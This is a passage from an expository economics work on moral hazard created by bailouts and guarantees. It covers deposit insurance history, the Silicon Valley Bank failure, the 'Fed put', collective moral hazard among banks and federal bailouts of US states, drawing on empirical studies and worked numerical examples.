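D·Φ(x + σ) − V·Φ(x), where x = [ln(D/V) − σ²/2]/σ

and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With V = 100, D = 92 and a volatility of 5 percent, the guarantee is worth about 0.09. At 15 percent it is worth about 2.6, nearly thirty times as much. An insurer that charges every bank the same premium thus rewards owners for choosing the more volatile assets.

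### Banks with and without a guarantee

The cleanest test of this theory comes from the American Midwest. Between 1907 and 1917, eight states passed laws insuring deposits in state-chartered banks. Federally chartered national banks could not join, so insured and uninsured banks operated in the same towns. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Stealing Deposits*, used the accounts of 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks from 1900 to 1920 to compare changes in insured banks with changes in national banks in the same states and in both kinds of bank in neighbouring states without insurance.

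Insurance raised a bank's deposits by about 31 percent and its loans by about 25 percent relative to these comparison groups. As a share of assets, its cash fell by 3.5 percentage points and its capital by 2.6 points, so it had less to cover withdrawals or losses. National banks in the same states increased both shares. Depositors had moved money away from state banks with little capital or many bad loans, but they largely stopped once a bank had insurance. Nebraska and South Dakota passed insurance laws in 1909 that took effect only years later, and state banks there did not pull ahead until the insurance started. This allowed Calomiris and Jaremski to rule out some other explanations.

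Most of the extra risk appeared where banks had a chance of large gains. During the First World War crop prices almost doubled, and insured banks expanded fastest in the counties that grew the crops with the largest price rises. In the years before the war, the cash ratio fell by only 0.4 points. A guarantee may therefore look harmless for years, until a tempting opportunity arises. This fits Trammell's explanation of why compensation is stronger in motor racing than in ordinary driving.

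Crop prices collapsed after 1920. The insurance funds were small, and the states did not back them. Every system suspended payment during the 1920s, and depositors lost money in all but the Texas system. Depositors had made the same dangerous mistake as in the laboratory example, relying on a protector that was weaker than they thought.

Felipe Aldunate made similar comparisons in an unpublished 2015 paper and found that insured banks gained deposits but took no more risk and failed no more often. He used three pairs of neighbouring states and only one year before and one year after each law, so he was much less likely to detect a change that built up over time. Calomiris and Jaremski's results deserve more weight, but they come from insurance systems with lax supervision and very low premiums, and their bank-by-bank estimates cover just three insured states.

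Cross-country evidence points the same way. In a 2002 study of 61 countries from 1980 to 1997, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found that countries with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have a banking crisis, especially if they had deregulated interest rates and had weak legal and regulatory institutions. The effect was larger where coverage was wider. Cause and effect are harder to separate in cross-country data because, as Calomiris and Jaremski point out, a government may introduce insurance when its banks are already becoming riskier.

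A bailout supports the bank itself and not just its depositors. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, tested how this affects risk using data on German banks from 1995 to 2006. Banks that need bailouts are already in trouble, so simply comparing them with other banks would make any bailout look harmful. Dam and Koetter therefore used regional politics to estimate each bank's chance of a rescue, assuming that politics had no direct effect on the risks banks took. When the expected chance of a bailout rose by two standard deviations, the chance of distress rose from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. The assumption is open to doubt, since local politicians who favour rescues may also press banks to make risky loans.

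*Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter 2011), an earlier draft with 3,517 banks, also tested whether supervisors could weaken the link between expected bailouts and risk. Warnings and restrictions on a bank's business did not weaken it. Measures aimed directly at managers, such as dismissal, did, and fines did to a lesser extent. This supports the argument for charges, provided that they fall on the people who make the decisions.

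The other German test came when the state stopped guaranteeing the debts of savings banks, which local governments own. The guarantee ended in stages between 2001 and 2005, after a legal challenge under European rules against subsidies. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014; 2012 draft titled *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*) followed the business customers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006. The banks dropped their riskiest borrowers, and the average borrower's score on a standard measure of financial health improved by 7.7 percent. The average loan shrank by 17.5 percent, and the remaining customers paid interest rates 0.88 percentage points higher. Other German banks showed no such changes. The interest estimate is less firm than the others, since the estimate in a 2010 version with the same title was 0.46 points.

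Some banks expect a rescue even without a formal guarantee. In 1984 the American authorities saved Continental Illinois, then one of the country's largest banks, and protected all its depositors and bondholders. A senior regulator told Congress that year that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail in a way that hurt their depositors. Critics called these banks "too big to fail," and their share prices rose when the news came out. The government faces a form of the Samaritan's dilemma with such banks, because letting one collapse would hurt everyone else.

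Weak banks also make the most use of a lender of last resort. In *Who Borrows from the Lender of Last Resort?* (2016), Itamar Drechsler and three co-authors examined the European Central Bank's loans during the European debt crisis, using records of the collateral each bank pledged. Banks with little capital borrowed more and pledged riskier collateral. They also used the loans to buy risky assets such as the bonds of distressed governments, so those assets moved from strong banks to weak ones. Bagehot would have expected the loans to go mainly to sound banks caught in a panic. The pattern looks more like the gamble in Merton's account, though governments in trouble may also have encouraged their banks to buy the bonds.

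### When a guarantee makes a bank safer

Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, studied the end of the same German guarantee and found, contrary to Gropp and colleagues, that savings banks took more risk afterwards. The savings banks' funding became more expensive because the Landesbanken, the large regional public banks they partly own, had lost their own guarantees and passed on the cost. Körner and Schnabel argue that these higher costs reduced the value of the savings banks' future business, so their managers had less to lose. Hainz, of the ifo Institute in Munich, also links the loss of the guarantee to lower credit ratings and higher funding costs for the Landesbanken.

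Economists call the value of a bank's future profits its charter value. Suppose the bank in the example above has a charter value of £W million, which it loses if it fails. If it makes the safe loans, the owners have 8 + W. If it gambles, they have 14 + W/2 on average, because the bank survives only half the time. They choose the safe loans when W is more than 12. A guarantee that makes funding cheaper raises W and so may make the owners more careful, even though it removes depositors' reason to monitor the bank. The two German studies could both be right if savings banks dropped their riskiest customers but took more risk elsewhere, in which case ending the guarantee did not clearly make them safer.

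Tito Cordella and Eduardo Levy Yeyati developed this argument in *Bank Bailouts* (2003). In their model, a central bank announces that it will rescue failing banks only when the whole economy is in trouble. A banker who avoids bad loans can then expect to survive a recession that is not his fault, which gives him more reason to protect the bank's future. This incentive can outweigh the moral hazard. The result depends on limiting when the central bank steps in, because if it rescued banks whatever the cause, a reckless banker could also expect to survive.

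Rafael Repullo's *Liquidity, Risk Taking, and the Lender of Last Resort* (2005) models a bank that chooses how much cash to hold and how risky its loans should be, and a lender that decides whether to help based on supervisors' reports. When the lender charges no penalty, the bank holds less cash than it would alone but makes loans of the same risk. When the lender charges a penalty rate, as Bagehot recommended, the bank holds more cash than it would without the penalty but makes riskier loans. The penalty reduces what the owners earn if the bank borrows and survives, but they lose nothing extra if it fails, so they gain less from making safe loans. More generally, a charge on actors that survive may encourage risk, whereas a charge on failure does not.

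The balance also seems to differ between normal times and crises. In a 2014 paper, Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu compared listed banks across countries before and during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Before the crisis, banks were riskier in countries with generous deposit insurance. During the crisis they were safer there, presumably because depositors did not panic. The harm in good times was larger than the benefit in the crisis, so the overall effect was bad, though it was smaller where supervision was strong.

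### Making owners pay

A deposit insurer can keep its promise to depositors while making the owners bear more of the loss. Governments have tried several ways of doing this, and the table shows how they would affect the choice between making safe loans and lending to the speculator. Payoffs are in millions of pounds. Capital is the owners' own money, and deposits make up the rest of the £100 million.

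| Arrangement | Owners' payoff from safe loans | Average payoff from the gamble | Better for owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free insurance, capital of 8 | 8 | 14 | Gamble |
| Premium equal to the insurer's expected loss, capital of 8 | 8 | 3 | Safe loans |
| Double liability, capital of 8 | 8 | 10 | Gamble |
| Double liability, capital of 12 | 12 | 10 | Safe loans |
| Free insurance, capital of 25 | 25 | 22.5 | Safe loans |

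Double liability means that when a bank fails, its shareholders lose their investment and may have to pay the same amount again. American national banks operated under this rule from 1863 until Congress abandoned it in the 1930s, after introducing federal deposit insurance. In the example, capital alone deters the gamble only when it exceeds £20 million, but with double liability £10 million is enough, because the owners could lose twice what they invested.

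Historical comparisons suggest that double liability worked. Aldunate and three colleagues, in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, compared about 4,200 state banks of similar size in neighbouring American states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability were 29 percent more likely to get into distress than banks whose shareholders faced extra liability. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran found a similar effect in nineteenth-century New England, where new laws began to shield a wife's property from her husband's debts. Bankers who married after the change, and so had less to lose, ran banks that carried more debt and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. But shareholders under double liability often could not pay, especially when many banks failed together, so the charge was smaller in practice than in law.

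A premium that rises with risk would remove the incentive to gamble, but the insurer must know the risk before it sets the premium. The United States charged all banks the same rate until the early 1990s, when Congress required rates that varied with risk. For about ten years after 1996, more than nine in ten banks paid nothing because the fund had reached its legal target. Insurers can also let banks choose whether to join, but safe banks then tend to leave. In Kansas, where insurance was voluntary, Calomiris and Jaremski found that uninsured banks had more capital and that the gap grew over time. The moral hazard was smaller there than in states with compulsory insurance, but the fund lost the members best able to support it.

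Modern governments rely mainly on capital rules. International standards, which central banks and supervisors agree in Basel, require banks to hold more capital against assets that count as riskier. The rules work only as well as the official risk weights, because a bank can comply while choosing assets whose weights understate their danger. They also depend on supervisors being willing to act when a bank's capital falls short.

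When a bank fails anyway, the authorities can take it over through a procedure called resolution, often during a weekend. They cancel the shareholders' claims, dismiss the managers and keep the accounts open or sell them to another bank. In larger cases they can also turn some of the bank's bonds into shares, so that bondholders absorb losses that would otherwise fall on taxpayers. Unlike a bailout, resolution keeps the bank's services running without preserving the owners' stake. A backstop enforcer could similarly take control of a dangerous project from those who ran it, to stop a disaster while still discouraging the next one.

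Officials do not always carry out their resolution plans. Switzerland had a detailed plan for Credit Suisse, one of its two largest banks, but in March 2023 the government instead arranged for UBS to buy the bank. Shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion Swiss francs, while holders of 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses received nothing. Normally bondholders lose money only after shareholders have lost everything. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that cancelling the bonds was unlawful.

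### Silicon Valley Bank

The largest recent test of deposit insurance came the same month, with the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank that served technology start-ups. SVB had put much of its money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. At the end of 2022 it had about $16 billion of capital and a loss of about $15 billion on bonds, which it did not have to include in its reported profits. More than nine-tenths of its deposits were above the insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. The next morning they asked for about $100 billion more, and regulators closed the bank.

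American law normally requires the FDIC to resolve a failed bank in whatever way costs its fund least, which would have left many large depositors with losses. Two days after SVB closed, officials invoked an exception for threats to the whole system and protected every depositor there and at Signature Bank in New York. Shareholders lost everything and senior managers lost their jobs. The FDIC collected the cost of the rescue, which it first put at about $16 billion, through a special levy on other banks, mainly those with large uninsured deposits.

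The owners therefore lost their whole investment, and owners of other banks had no reason to expect to keep theirs after a failure. The moral hazard here comes from the depositors. Companies with millions in a single account learned that the government might rescue them, so they now have less reason to ask how their bank invests. But their vigilance had done little good before the rescue either. Uninsured depositors barely reacted for months after SVB's published accounts showed its bond losses, and then fled in two days. The farm-state depositors in Calomiris and Jaremski's data had reacted sooner, gradually moving their money out of weak banks.

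The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also departed from Bagehot. In 2023 it opened a programme that lent to banks for up to a year against government-backed bonds at face value, with almost no penalty. Bagehot would have ignored a fall in bond prices caused by panic, but this fall was real because it came from higher interest rates, so a bank could borrow more than its collateral was worth. By the end of the year the programme's rate had dropped below the rate the Federal Reserve paid on banks' deposits with it, and some banks borrowed to earn the difference. The Federal Reserve raised the programme's rate in January 2024 and stopped making new loans in March.

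The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, published in April 2023, blamed the bank's managers first but also the Fed's supervisors. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. Supervisors had observed the carelessness, which the laboratory's enforcer found hard to do, but had not forced the bank to fix the problems. This fits Dam and Koetter's result that warnings alone do not reduce moral hazard.

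Erica Jiang and three co-authors estimated in 2023 that American banks' assets were worth about $2 trillion less than their books showed, and that if half of all uninsured depositors withdrew, nearly 190 banks would be unable to cover even their insured deposits in full. Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner used payment records to identify 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023, far more than failed. Most survived by borrowing and by paying more for deposits. These results support the officials who feared contagion, but the rescue makes it impossible to know how far the runs would have spread without it.

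In May 2023 the FDIC set out three options for reform: keep a limit, insure all deposits, or raise the limit only for the accounts that businesses use to pay staff and suppliers. It preferred the last, because these accounts cause much of the damage in a run and the businesses that hold them are poorly placed to judge a bank. In 2025 two American senators, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed a $10 million limit for many business accounts. That December, Britain raised its general limit from £85,000 to £120,000. American regulators also relaxed a capital rule for the largest banks, effective April 2026. If governments widen guarantees while requiring less capital, Merton's option becomes more valuable to bank owners, and supervisors have to do more to limit risk-taking.

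## Central banks that support falling markets

A lender of last resort usually helps one bank at a time, but a central bank that cuts interest rates or buys bonds during a slump helps everyone who owns shares or bonds, whether or not they asked for it. Critics say investors have learned to count on this help and take more risk because of it.

### What investors think they own

Merton treated deposit insurance as a put option, which lets its owner sell something at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Suppose an investor has a share worth £100 and a put with an exercise price of £75. If the share falls to £60, she can still sell it for £75. If it rises to £150, she ignores the put and keeps the gain. She would normally have to pay for this protection.

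People speak of a "central bank put" when investors believe the central bank will stop prices from falling too far but will not stop them from rising. Investors pay nothing for this put, but they have to guess its exercise price from the central bank's past actions, and the central bank decides when to honour it. The central bank usually supports share prices by cutting interest rates, and rarely by buying shares. Lower rates make future profits worth more today and help struggling borrowers refinance.

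The idea that the Federal Reserve supports falling markets goes back to October 1987, when American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in one day. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman for just two months, cut interest rates and supplied banks with cash, and the market recovered. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998, the Federal Reserve persuaded the fund's bankers to rescue it with their own money, and then cut rates three times. By January 2001 the *Financial Times* was calling the "Greenspan put" official. NBER's *Why Does the Federal Reserve React to Market Downturns* (2020) traces investors' faith in a "Fed put" to 1998 and to the rate cuts that followed the bursting of the technology bubble in 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and the start of the pandemic in 2020. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve also promised, for the first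 time, to buy the bonds of ordinary companies.

Around 2000, investors expected the Federal Reserve to support a falling stock market. *Moral Hazard and the US Stock Market* (Miller, Weller and Zhang, 2001) cites a small survey of fund managers and chief economists in London and New York. All of them thought that the Federal Reserve reacted more to falls than to rises, and all but two thought that this partly explained the high price of American shares. The paper also cites a survey of more than 2,000 individual investors, only 16 percent of whom knew that they had no insurance against stock market losses or investment fraud. That survey is weaker evidence, because respondents may have been thinking of an official insurance scheme rather than interest rates.

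### How belief in a floor raises prices

Miller and colleagues start from a standard formula for the value of shares:

price = dividend / (safe interest rate + risk premium − dividend growth)

The risk premium is the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds. With a safe rate of 3.5 percent, a premium of 4.3 percent and dividend growth of 3 percent, a dividend of £1 a year is worth about £21 under the constant-growth formula. If investors come to believe that the Federal Reserve will never let the market fall more than 25 percent below its last peak, they value their shares as if each came with a free put. Midway between the floor and the peak, shares then cost about 50 percent more than the formula implies. Someone who used the formula without knowing about the put would conclude that the risk premium had fallen to 2.6 percent, although investors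 disliked risk as much as before.

The put is worth most when investors are about to use it. When the index peaks at 100, it would be worth about 78 if investors didn't believe the central bank would support it. If dividends then shrink until the index reaches the floor of 75, it would be worth only about 32 without that belief. Investors who discovered at that moment that no help was coming would lose more than half of their remaining money. The virus laboratory's director faced the same danger when she overestimated her enforcer, but here the mistaken belief also raises the price of what people stand to lose.

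Miller and colleagues think the belief was mistaken, because a central bank can stop a panic but cannot protect shares from poor company earnings. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell from about 1,500 in August 2000 to about 1,100 a year later. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates eleven times in 2001, yet by October 2002 the index had lost nearly half its value, so any floor was much lower than 25 percent below the peak.

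A high share price leads to moral hazard when investors borrow to buy more shares, or when companies use the cheap capital for projects that would not be worth the risk if investors demanded the full risk premium. Miller and colleagues model the share price but not these responses, which have to be inferred.

### Does the Federal Reserve respond to falling shares?

Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen (2021), in *The Economics of the Fed Put*, found that falls in share prices have predicted Federal Reserve interest rate cuts since the mid-1990s. Negative mentions of the stock market in documents from the Fed's rate-setting committee also predicted cuts. The policymakers mainly worried that people who had lost money on shares would spend less. To a lesser extent, they treated the market as a forecast of the economy.

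Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found little evidence that the Federal Reserve had cut rates by more than the effect of falling shares on its growth forecasts would justify. This answers the charge that it was serving shareholders at everyone else's expense. It does not settle whether the Federal Reserve's help encouraged investors to take risks, because the study looked mainly at the Federal Reserve rather than at how investors behaved. Policymakers knew that the put could encourage risk-taking, but this worry seems to have had little effect on their decisions, as one would expect from the Samaritan's dilemma.

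### Why it can pay to fail together

The virus laboratory's enforcer helped the director regardless of what other laboratories did. But an interest rate cut affects every firm, and a central bank will not make one to save a single careless firm. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, therefore model each bank's best choice as depending on how many others are taking the same risk.

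Suppose that 100 banks have each financed long projects, and that in a crisis each bank must find £100 million to finish them. Investors will lend only £60 million against the projects' future earnings. A careful bank therefore keeps £40 million in cash, so in good times it lends less and earns less than a careless bank that keeps none.

In the crisis, the central bank can cut rates far enough that investors will lend the whole £100 million. Cheap money also finances worthless projects elsewhere in the economy. Suppose this waste costs £1 billion however many banks need help, and finishing one bank's projects is worth £50 million to the public after subtracting what savers lose from lower rates. Cutting rates is then worthwhile only if more than 20 banks are short of cash.

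If the other 99 banks are careful, a careless bank gets no help and has to abandon its projects. If the other 99 are careless, the central bank will cut rates, so a careful bank has given up profit for protection it did not need. As Farhi and Tirole put it, it is "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." Once all banks are careful, or all are careless, the situation sustains itself, as in a bank run. Society is better off when every bank is careful, but bankers earn more when none is.

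Once most banks are short of cash, cutting rates is the central bank's best option, so a promise never to cut would be no more believable than a promise never to protect Kydland and Prescott's flood plain. Cutting rates also makes the next crisis more likely, because it makes short-term borrowing cheaper and bankers have learned to expect cuts in a crisis.

Farhi and Tirole then let the banks in their model choose when they will be in trouble as well as how much cash to keep. A bank can borrow cheaply if it gets into trouble along with the rest, but must borrow at normal rates if it gets into trouble alone. So every bank arranges its risks to go wrong at the same time as everyone else's. Finance theory normally predicts the opposite, since an investment that pays when all others are failing is especially valuable. Economists call the general problem collective moral hazard.

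The remedy in the model is to require every bank to hold the £40 million. The central bank then has no reason to cut rates, and the careless outcome disappears. Breaking up large banks does not help, because the outcome depends on the total shortage, not the size of any one bank. Subsidizing cash makes the problem worse, because banks use the subsidy to expand. If regulation is costly, the regulator should begin with the banks that the central bank would be most tempted to rescue.

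A backstop enforcer would have to stop a catastrophe whether one laboratory caused it or fifty did, but the penalty might depend on how many were responsible. An enforcer could close one laboratory that broke the rules with little harm to medicine, but closing fifty could halt vaccine research for years. Each director who expected leniency in that case would have a reason to break whichever rules the others were breaking.

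### A two-bank example

Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) reached a similar result by a different argument in *Too many to fail*. In their model, the regulator's choice depends on whether anyone is left to buy a failed bank. If few banks fail, the survivors can take them over. If many fail at once, the regulator finds it best to bail out some or all of them, so banks have a reason to herd.

Suppose two banks can each lend either to farmers or to property developers. Each kind of loan goes bad one year in ten, independently of the other. A bank's owners earn £10 million if its loans are good. If only one bank fails, its owners get nothing, and the surviving bank buys the business cheaply and gains £2 million. If both fail, there is no buyer, so the government rescues both and leaves each bank's owners with a stake worth £6 million.

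If the banks lend to different sectors, a bank's owners expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 6, or £9.24 million. If both lend to the same sector, the owners expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6, or £9.6 million, so they choose the same sector. Each bank still fails one year in ten, so a supervisor who examined them separately would notice no change. But the chance that both fail rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, so the expected cost of bailouts also rises tenfold.

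The banks herd whenever the owners' stake after a joint rescue is worth more than the profit a sole survivor can make by buying a failed bank cheaply. A government can discourage herding by reducing that stake or increasing that profit. *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2004) proposes doing both, by partly nationalizing rescued banks and selling failed ones at a discount. The table shows the effect on the owners' expected payoff, in millions of pounds.

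| Policy | Stake after a joint rescue | Gain to a sole survivor | Different sectors | Same sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rescue, ordinary sale | 6 | 2 | 9.24 | 9.60 |
| State takes most of each rescued bank | 1 | 2 | 9.19 | 9.10 |
| Failed bank sold at a deep discount | 6 | 7 | 9.69 | 9.60 |

Small banks have a stronger reason to herd than large banks do. The government may save a large bank even if it fails alone, but a small bank can expect help only if many banks fail together. A small bank is also less likely to be able to buy a failed rival.

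British pension funds are a recent example of many institutions exposed to one shock. Many had borrowed to buy more government bonds, which matched the pensions they owed. When bond prices dropped in September 2022, lenders demanded more security, and the funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought about £19 billion of bonds and stopped on the date it had announced. Carolyn Sissoko, a critic of such interventions, suggested that the funds' designers had expected the Bank to act. A more innocent explanation is that funds with similar obligations bought similar protection. The Bank later recommended that the funds keep enough in reserve to withstand a much larger shock, which is close to Farhi and Tirole's remedy.

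### How much of the 2020 recovery was a promise

On 23 March 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds with investment-grade ratings, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. Their prices rose by about 7.5 percent that day. Their market value rose by between $500 billion and $1 trillion, yet the Federal Reserve eventually bought less than $15 billion.

Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2023), in *Whatever It Takes*, used option prices to investigate why such a small purchase had such a large effect. A put with a low exercise price pays only if bonds do very badly, so its price depends on what investors expect in bad conditions. They compared options with many exercise prices to estimate how likely investors thought each future bond price was, before and after the announcement. They then matched the two sets of forecasts by probability. For example, if investors first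 saw a one-in-five chance of bonds falling below 85, and after the announcement saw the same chance of bonds falling below 95, the expected support in that state was about 12 percent.

The support they found looked much like a put. Where bonds would have lost 30 percent without help, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise their price by 35 percent, leaving them about 5 percent down. Where bonds would have gained 10 percent without help, investors expected it to add only 1 percent. At least half of the recovery came from this extra help in bad states. If each dollar of purchases always moves prices by the same amount, investors must have expected the Federal Reserve to buy about 30 times as much after a 30 percent fall as it actually bought.

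The method relies on investors' general fear of risk staying the same between the two sets of prices. Haddad and colleagues checked this using shares and riskier corporate bonds, which did not react to the announcement as they should have if investors had simply become calmer. The pattern remained after they adjusted for changes in the riskiness of the bonds themselves, and it appeared, with varying strength, in earlier interventions in the United States, Japan and the euro area.

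Investors thus inferred a mandate from a single announcement about a policy that had no track record. The first time a backstop enforcer stepped in, it could create a put in the same way, even if it had promised nothing. Its later interventions might seem to have little effect on behaviour, because people would already have adjusted to the first.

### Is the central bank just doing its job?

Defenders of the Federal Reserve reply that Congress told it to pursue high employment and stable prices. They argue that the Fed should therefore cut rates if a fall in shares is about to reduce spending, and that shareholders benefit only because they are part of the economy. Higher share prices may also be justified. Miller and colleagues accept that good crisis management makes shares safer. If a disaster halves dividends once in fifty years on average, investors with ordinary attitudes to risk might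 demand up to four percentage points of extra return a year to cover it. A central bank that prevented such disasters would remove the need for that extra return, and shares would rise without investors being deceived.

*Moral Hazard Misconceptions*, a paper by Gideon Bornstein and Guido Lorenzoni, goes further and disputes that a rescue after a crisis must cause too much borrowing before it. When heavily indebted people cut their spending in a slump, other people lose income. Borrowers do not take this into account, so they borrow too much beforehand if the central bank does nothing in the slump. If it keeps spending up, their debts no longer hurt others in this way, and in some of the paper's examples the excessive borrowing disappears. Bornstein and Lorenzoni show only that moral hazard is not inevitable. Their disagreement with Farhi and Tirole depends largely on whether the rescue imposes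 costs on people who did not borrow, such as savers who earn less and taxpayers who cover bad loans.

Higher prices cannot settle the matter, since both sides expect them. The 2020 study, in which Haddad and colleagues compared corporate bonds with a substitute built from government bonds and insurance against default, gives mixed evidence. The announcement worked almost entirely by making it less likely that the prices of the two would drift far apart, as they do when a market seizes up. Investors seem to have expected protection from panic more than from bad loans, which is close to what Bagehot wanted. After the programme ended, however, the extra interest that companies paid over the government's rate was lower than the price of options on their shares implied. Haddad and colleagues thought that this could encourage moral hazard among companies and investors. They wrote in the 2023 draft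 that such promises "persistently distort" prices, but the published version, *Whatever It Takes* (Haddad, Moreira and Muir, 2025), uses the milder "alter."

Better evidence would come from what companies did with the money. If the promise only calmed a panic, firms whose bonds qualified should have borrowed to get through the pandemic and repaid the debt afterwards. If it caused moral hazard, they should have kept more debt, held less cash or made riskier investments than similar firms whose credit ratings were just too low to qualify. A clean comparison would be hard, because on 9 April 2020, less than three weeks after the first announcement, the Federal Reserve extended its promise to some companies that had recently lost their investment-grade ratings.

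## Bailouts of indebted governments

A province or member state is more like a lower-level actor than a bank or investor is, because it governs itself under a stronger government. It chooses its own leaders, sets its own budget and makes its own mistakes. The national government may leave it alone for decades, then have only weeks to decide whether to pay its debts.

### The soft budget constraint

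In the 1970s the Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned firms in socialist economies and noticed that those that lost money hardly ever closed. The state kept them going with subsidies, tax relief, cheap loans or permission to raise their prices. Kornai said that such firms had a soft budget constraint, whereas a firm with a hard one must live on what it earns or shut down. The constraint is soft because managers expect to be rescued, so even a firm that has never had a subsidy may overspend if its managers have seen the state rescue others. Managers in this position cared little about costs and put their effort into pleading with ministries.

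Economists now apply the idea to any organisation that expects a stronger one to cover its losses. Suppose a province borrows £100 million for a tramway that is worth only £80 million to its residents. When the loan falls due, the province can find only £40 million. A default would close schools and frighten lenders away from other provinces, doing £90 million of damage, of which the province's own residents would suffer £50 million. To prevent this, the national government pays the missing £60 million. The residents get an £80 million tramway for £40 million. If they had expected the government to refuse, they would have counted both the £40 million repayment and their £50 million share of the damage, and would not have built the tramway. The lenders would also have been more careful, because they could have lost £60 million.

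A national government with an indebted province is in the same position as the government that could not refuse to protect the flood plain. In *Hamilton's Paradox* (2006), the political scientist Jonathan Rodden explained why some national governments find it harder than others to refuse a bailout. If a province raises most of its money through its own taxes, voters and lenders hold it responsible for its debts, and it can raise those taxes when a loan falls due. If most of its money comes from the centre, it has few taxes to raise, so schools soon close and nurses go unpaid if the centre refuses to help. Voters then blame the centre because it was already paying for the schools. Lenders therefore expect a bailout and lend at low interest rates even to a badly run province.

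Rodden's 2002 comparison of countries fits this account. Provincial and local governments ran large and lasting deficits where they depended on grants from the centre and were free to borrow. They kept their budgets balanced where the centre restricted their borrowing, or where they had wide powers both to tax and to borrow. A backstop enforcer that left states to fund and run themselves would escape blame for their ordinary failures, but it would still have to act when a failure threatened everyone else.

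### Rescue in 1790 and refusal in the 1840s

The United States has both bailed out its states and refused to. In 1790 the states still owed large debts from the War of Independence, and Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, proposed that the new federal government take them over. Henning and Kessler (2012), in *Fiscal federalism*, put the amount at $18.3 million in 1790. It rose to $22.5 million, about 12 percent of the country's estimated 1790 output, once the states had settled their accounts with one another.

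Hamilton argued that the federal government should take over the states' debts because the states had borrowed for a common purpose, and he wanted their creditors to have a stake in the federal government's power to tax. Opponents replied that speculators had bought up the debt from distressed owners, and that Virginia would gain less than Massachusetts. Congress rejected the plan once and then passed it in a bargain that also moved the capital to the District of Columbia. The creditors did not get everything they were owed, because some of the new bonds Hamilton offered them paid 3 percent interest instead of 6, or paid no interest for ten years.

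The federal government took over state debts again after the War of 1812, and until 1840 it never refused a request. In his Nobel lecture, *United States then, Europe now*, Sargent (2011) argues that the 1790 takeover led people to expect, without good reason, that there would be later ones. A takeover at a country's founding can be part of the deal that gives the central government its power to tax, as Sargent explains elsewhere, but a later one gives states a reason to borrow too much.

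US states borrowed heavily in the 1830s to build canals and railways and to set up banks. According to Wallis, Sylla and Grinath (2004), in *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation*, they owed $198 million by 1841. In 1841 and 1842 eight states and the Territory of Florida, which together owed about $118 million of this, stopped paying. Five of the nine repudiated some or all of their debt, meaning they denied any duty to pay it.

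William Cost Johnson, a congressman from Maryland, one of the defaulting states, proposed that the federal government take over the states' debts as it had in 1790. Opponents objected to the cost, the unequal treatment of states and the moral hazard, and the proposal failed. Henning and Kessler argue that Congress could safely refuse because the states had borrowed mainly for local projects and American banks held too few of the bonds for the defaults to spread far. Financially sound states also outnumbered deeply indebted ones, and the country relied less on foreign capital than it had in 1790.

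Refusing a bailout still did damage, as the bonds of sound states fell in price and European lenders cut off the federal government in 1842. British and Dutch investors held about 70 percent of the debt in default, and the former president John Quincy Adams seems to have thought another war with Britain likely if the federal government did not pay. Congress had one reputation to protect with its creditors, who cared whether Americans paid their debts, and another with the states. As Sargent points out, it wanted to send them different messages.

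Between 1842 and 1852, eleven states wrote new constitutions that required legislators to raise taxes whenever they issued bonds, and to ask voters to approve the taxes. Henning and Kessler count nineteen states that adopted some kind of balanced budget rule between 1842 and 1857, including some that had never defaulted. The federal government did not ask for these rules. It has not bailed out a state since, and its only exception to this policy is the District of Columbia, over which Congress has special authority.

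The restraint had limits. State debts stood at about $247 million by 1860, and after the Civil War eight southern states repudiated or otherwise cut their debts by another $116 million. Strict budget rules do seem to help. The economists Henning Bohn and Robert Inman estimated in 1996 that requiring a balanced budget at the end of the year reduces the chance of a deficit from 26 to 11 percent. But thrifty voters may both adopt strict rules and elect thrifty governments, so the rules may explain only part of the difference.

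It is unclear how much of the borrowing came from hopes of a rescue. Henning and Kessler think moral hazard was substantial, and foreign creditors claimed that the federal government had implicitly guaranteed the bonds. Wallis and colleagues trace the borrowing to a land boom instead. Western states had agreed not to tax land until five years after the federal government sold it, so in 1836 they expected a large rise in revenue and borrowed against it. Indiana then raised its property tax to the highest real rate of any state to keep paying its debts, but defaulted because land values had fallen by more than half. A state that expected a federal rescue is unlikely to have taxed itself so heavily first. Pennsylvania, which put off a property tax until it was too late, fits the moral hazard explanation better, though its politicians may simply have hated direct taxes. The precedent of 1790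 probably misled lenders rather than states, if it misled anyone.

### Swedish municipalities and German states

Sweden provides a better measure because its central government helped local ones so often. In *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, Pettersson-Lidbom (2010) studied 1,408 discretionary grants that the central government made to municipalities between 1979 and 1992, about a hundred a year in a country with fewer than 300 municipalities. Pettersson-Lidbom estimated that a municipality increased its debt by more than 20 percent on average when it went from a hard to a soft budget constraint.

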